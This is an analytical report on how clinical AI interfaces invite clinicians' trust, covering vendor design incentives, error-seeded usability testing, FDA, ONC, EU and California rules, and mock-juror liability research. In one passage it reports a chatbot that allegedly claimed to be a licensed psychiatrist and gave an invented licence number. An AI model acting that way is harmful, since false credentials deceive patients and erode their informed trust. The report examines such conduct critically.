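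Good results can more easily justify a pause or a checklist, provided that clinicians know its purpose and have agreed to it. A surgical team that agrees to check the patient's name before every operation has a reason for pausing, even though nobody states it during the pause. The agreement should end if the pause harms patients, so someone has to keep measuring how the pause affects clinicians' responses to both good and bad advice.

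### When the vendor chooses the cues

People who argue about trust in medical AI often have a stake in the answer. Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the *JAMA* essay, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI primary care company run by his son Neal, who is also a co-author. The Medical Republic adds that Emanuel, another co-author, is a venture partner at an investment firm with health care holdings. The AMA represents doctors, whose work is in question. These interests are a reason to read both sides carefully, but anyone can check their arguments against the studies they cite.

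A clinician can't do that with an interface cue, because she doesn't know which other versions the vendor tried or why it chose this one. If the vendor earns more when clinicians use its tool more, it has a financial reason to prefer whichever version they accept most often. Klenk describes software that automatically compares two designs and adopts the "winning" one. Someone who uses it only to increase sales can end up with a manipulative design without intending to.

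Suppose a vendor tests two screens, each on 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Assume that clinicians make a mistake whenever they accept a wrong output or reject a right one:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 720 | 765 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 80 |
| All outputs accepted | 750 | 845 |
| Clinicians' mistakes | 210 | 215 |

Clinicians accept advice much more often with Screen B, but they also accept far more wrong advice and make slightly more mistakes, which a vendor that records only clicks won't see.

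Testing cues on wrong outputs before release would expose the problem. Ordinary usability testing would miss it because, as Kostick-Quenet and Gerke point out, it usually has a few evaluators judge qualities such as ease of navigation and satisfaction. They call for tests of how people use a tool in realistic settings and of ways to shape that use. Such a test could mix planted errors with correct advice. It needs both because a screen that frightened clinicians into rejecting everything would score perfectly on errors alone.

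To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in how often clinicians accept wrong advice, the test would need about 350 independent judgments of wrong outputs for each screen, and more if each clinician judged several. At a natural error rate of 10%, researchers would have to show about 3,500 outputs per screen, so planting errors is more practical.

A vendor that ran the test alone would still have a conflict of interest. It could choose errors that any doctor would notice, or change the screen a month after the test. A hospital or an independent laboratory should therefore select the errors from the tool's real mistakes, set the pass mark in advance and repeat the test when the cues change. If hospitals bought tools partly on the results, vendors would also have a financial reason to help clinicians reject bad advice.

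Even a cue that passes the test might affect clinicians' trust without giving them reasons for it. The test can show that a friendly face does no measurable harm at the tool's current accuracy, but to learn whether clinicians would accept the face if they knew why it was there, the vendor would have to tell them and ask.

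## What do regulators and courts require when an interface invites reliance?

Regulators mostly ask whether clinicians can find out what a tool's advice is based on. They seldom ask whether the interface helps clinicians reject bad advice, which a test with planted errors would measure. Courts decide who was at fault after a patient has been harmed.

### How decision support escapes device regulation

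In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and its developer may need clearance from the FDA before selling it. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which covers only software that meets all four of these criteria:

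1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. Its developer intends it to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

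Under the first criterion, skin-lesion classifiers and chest X-ray readers are devices no matter how good their explanations are. The fourth criterion therefore matters most for tools that work from the patient's record, such as readmission scores and prescribing advice.

The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends rather than what clinicians do, so a tool could meet it by providing a clear account of its reasoning that hardly anyone opens. In terms of Voerman and Nickel's test, the law requires developers to make good reasons available but not to ensure that clinicians' trust is based on them.

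### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA said exempt software should offer more than one recommendation. Software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion for exemption, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, calls the new position a significant departure.

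This relaxation may do little harm. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong answers far more often when they saw a list of five diagnoses than when they saw only one. But the new policy depends on someone judging that only one option is appropriate, and the developer has an interest in that judgment.

The guidance is also more lenient toward risk scores. It gives the example of a tool that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would still be a regulated device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

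The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It used to discuss this under the third criterion but now does so mainly under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the overall approach is unchanged and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is clearly a device, though.

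The FDA has also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion. Its definition includes errors of omission, where someone fails to act because nothing prompted them to, as when a doctor overlooks a frail patient whose readmission score is green.

Cooley complains that the agency supports its concern with a single article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004, before smartphones were common. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the concern is still justified. Much newer experiments, including the one in which radiologists were given wrong suggestions while grading mammograms, have found that automated advice can lead clinicians to make serious errors.

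### What the screen or label should show

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about the patient, and how good that information has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including whether the data resemble the clinician's own patients
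- relevant facts about the patient at hand, including missing or unexpected data

Developers should lead with the information that matters most to the decision and make further detail available. They owe clinicians an adequate account even if the algorithm is proprietary.

In one of the FDA's examples, a hypothetical tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its label states that the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. Despite this disclosure, the tool is a device because clinicians can't see which parts of the record it uses, how the cases varied in breast density or ethnicity, or which factors led to a particular suggestion.

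Duke's readmission score is harder to classify. A 30-day forecast seems less urgent than a 24-hour one, but the FDA classes a tool that uses daily measurements to predict hospital admission for heart failure as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. Whether Duke's score meets the fourth criterion would depend on the information provided with the colour. The guidance allows developers to put this information in the labelling, where a busy doctor may never see it.

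The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their design meets the fourth criterion. It does not set a minimum rate at which clinicians must catch wrong advice. The guidance is not binding, though the four criteria are law.

### The end of compulsory model cards

A second set of federal rules covers the electronic record systems in which many tools appear. Developers don't have to certify these systems, but hospitals and doctors need certified ones to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of doctors reported having a certified system.

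A rule from that year, known as HTI-1, required certified systems to support "source attributes", facts about how a tool works and how its developer built and tested it, similar to those in a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these attributes included who developed and funded the tool, whether it used demographic data, what it was for, which uses were out of scope, and what data the developer trained and tested it on. Users had to be able to read a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

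The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is now abolishing that requirement. It published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review (2026) reports that the rule removes the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and laws against discrimination.

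ONC's main reasons are that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information, and that the agency wants to free developers' time for work that customers value. The government estimates that the whole rule, which also drops many requirements unrelated to AI, will save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

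TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they are. Other hospital and clinician commenters argued that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves. Some also feared that developers would charge extra for features they no longer had to provide. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's reply that customers are probably paying for such features already and may now be able to see what each one costs. ONC also assumes that developers will invest their savings in innovation instead of lowering prices.

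The claim that clinicians ignored the information is plausible, since fuller descriptions made little difference to physicians in the survey about an imaginary tool. But other people could use the information too. A hospital committee might read the description once, learn that the developer had never tested the tool on children, and switch it off in the paediatric ward. The usage figures would show only one reader, even though the decision would protect every child on the ward.

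Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power. A California Legislature analysis cites a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their electronic records vendor. A hospital that relies on its records vendor for models can't easily threaten to buy elsewhere. ONC has indicated it may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

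### Europe's duty to make people aware

On paper, the European Union's AI Act requires more of developers. Under Article 13, they must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and provide instructions that include the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias".

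Making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal. A developer might try to meet it with an on-screen warning that people tend to over-rely on AI, and a tired radiologist could read the warning and still accept the next wrong finding. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this awareness duty will be hard to enforce. They also think the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A hospital that doubles its radiologists' workload makes over-reliance more likely, whatever the developer displays on the screen.

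A regulator could read the general requirement of effective oversight more strictly. If experiments showed that clinicians using a particular screen nearly always accepted the AI tool's errors, the regulator would have good grounds to say that they weren't overseeing the tool effectively.

None of this binds medical tools yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by a year. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028 to medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing device law already gives equal or better protection, and some of the Act's requirements will then apply only in part. Developers are still waiting for most of the technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*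 (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

Some of the Act's other provisions already apply. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) lists a duty, in force since August 2026, to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. It also lists a duty on developers and hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Act has also banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban covers only harmful manipulation, so it probably doesn't apply to a smiling assistant that nudges nurses towards advice that is usually right, even if the smile fails Klenk's test.

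### White coats and borrowed titles

American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating how an AI presents itself. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits AI from presenting itself as a licensed health professional. PYMNTS's *California Bill Targets Misleading AI Used in Healthcare*, written while the bill was before the state senate, quotes it as banning terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a licence. The ban covers a product's "advertising or functionality", so it applies to the interface as well as its marketing. Licensing boards can act against the companies that develop or deploy the AI.

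The article also reports a lawyer's view that developers would have to remove wording or imagery suggesting doctor-level guidance, and that phrases such as "clinician-guided" might be risky unless licensed professionals were involved. A discharge assistant called "Dr Maya" would be an obvious problem. The photograph of a smiling young doctor in Pak and colleagues' diabetes app is a less clear case, because the quoted words mention terms, letters and phrases but not pictures.

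Nevada, Colorado and Tennessee prohibit companies from representing AI as a therapist. Pennsylvania's medical board has relied on older law against practising medicine without a licence. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the board's May 2026 complaint about a chatbot named Emilie that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. The company replies that its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers. Holland & Knight thinks the case focuses on what the chatbot claimed and did, and not only on what the company says it intended.

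These laws mainly protect the public. A nurse on a ward knows the discharge assistant is software, so a false title is less likely to deceive her. The laws remove one dishonest way of inviting trust, but a developer can still give the assistant a first name, a warm voice and a confident manner.

### California's split decision

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on clinical decision support and vetoed a third. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains all three.

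SB 503 requires developers to give hospitals and other deployers a statement of an AI tool's intended uses and foreseeable risks, along with documentation of its training data, performance and evaluation for bias. Deployers must monitor the tool's effects. For Californian hospitals, these requirements replace much of what HTI-5 removes, but SB 503 does not require the information to appear on the clinician's screen.

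AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' ability to use independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It also prohibits these providers from letting AI perform a licensed professional's clinical functions on its own. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

"Reasonable steps" could cover the interface. A hospital would have to justify using a tool that made advice much harder to reject than to accept. But the duty falls on health care providers, not on the company that designed the interface, and Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) adds that a physician who violates the law falls under the state medical board's jurisdiction.

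The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have removed a liability defence for the companies and hospitals that developed, selected or deployed a tool. If the tool's advice harmed a patient, they could not have argued that the clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between their own conduct and the harm. The bill would also have protected staff from retaliation for following or rejecting a tool's advice. Newsom objected to the standard of evidence, which he considered impractical, and to asking the labour commissioner to judge clinical care. These objections seem to concern the retaliation rules, so his view of the liability rule is unclear.

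### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

A radiologist accused of malpractice is held to the standard of a reasonably prudent radiologist in similar circumstances. An experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested whether the order in which she uses AI affects how people apply that standard. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment. The experiment's lead author, Michael Bernstein, also ran the pilot study of boxes and saved results.

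In one study, 282 mock jurors read about a hypothetical case in which an AI flagged an abnormality and the radiologist missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% of the jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care. When she had read it both before and after, 53% did. The mistake was the same, so the jurors were responding to how she had reached it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That description fits poorly, since she disagreed with the AI, but jurors may have felt that she hadn't given the scan enough independent thought.

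The result gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read images before seeing the AI's output. Bernstein and colleagues expect a double reading to reduce automation bias too, but acknowledge that it may take longer. Results were mixed for veterinary radiologists who committed to a reading first, so the practice may protect doctors in court more reliably than it protects patients.

Jurors also seem to be harsher on a radiologist who misses something after contradicting an AI than on one who misses it without any AI. This gives some support to the pilot study's suggestion that agreeing with a tool seems legally safer. Bernstein told the health news site AJMC (2026) that people may believe AI is more accurate than it is. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. A radiologist who knows that most of a tool's flags are false alarms has a good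 reason to reject some of them, and a screen that recorded that rate at the time would help her show a jury that reason.

Participants in the experiment read a short account at home and, unlike real jurors, didn't hear witnesses or argue with other jurors. The experiment also didn't test cases where the AI misses an abnormality and the radiologist agrees with it, which is the usual form of over-reliance.

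### Inviting reliance and leaving the clinician responsible

The law divides responsibility differently from Nickel's moral argument:

| Source of the duty | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Developer | No one directly; it is a condition of avoiding device rules | A way to review the basis for the advice |
| EU Articles 13 and 14, from August 2028 for medical devices | Mainly the developer | Hospitals and their staff | Instructions and the means to oversee the tool |
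| SB 503, from January 2027 | Developer | Hospitals and other deployers | Documentation of uses, risks and performance |
| AB 1979, from January 2027 | Hospitals, clinics and practices | Clinicians and, through them, patients | Reasonable steps to protect independent judgment |
| Malpractice law | Clinician | Patient | The care of a reasonably prudent professional |
| Nickel's moral argument | Developer, including the hospital | Clinician | A tool that deserves the trust they invited |

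The clearest gap is between the first row and the last. Suppose a prescribing tool meets all four FDA criteria, with a thorough account of its data and testing one click away. Its main screen has a friendly face, a confident sentence and a large button marked "Accept". A pharmacist who has used it safely for months accepts a wrong dose, and the patient sues. The developer can try to blame the pharmacist by repeating the claim that kept the tool out of device regulation, that she could review the basis for the advice and was never meant to rely primarily on it.

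A court might reject that argument, but the developer can still make it in California because AB 2575, which would have barred a version of it, was vetoed. Morally, the argument is as weak as a general disclaimer on a screen designed to win her trust.

The FDA could narrow the gap without a new law by treating the interface as evidence of the developer's intent. It already considers how automated the software is and how much time the clinician has. It could also ask whether the main screen encourages clinicians to accept advice without looking at its basis, and whether the vendor's own tests showed that users did so. The Pennsylvania complaint takes a similar approach to chatbots, holding a company to what its product told people as well as to its disclaimer.
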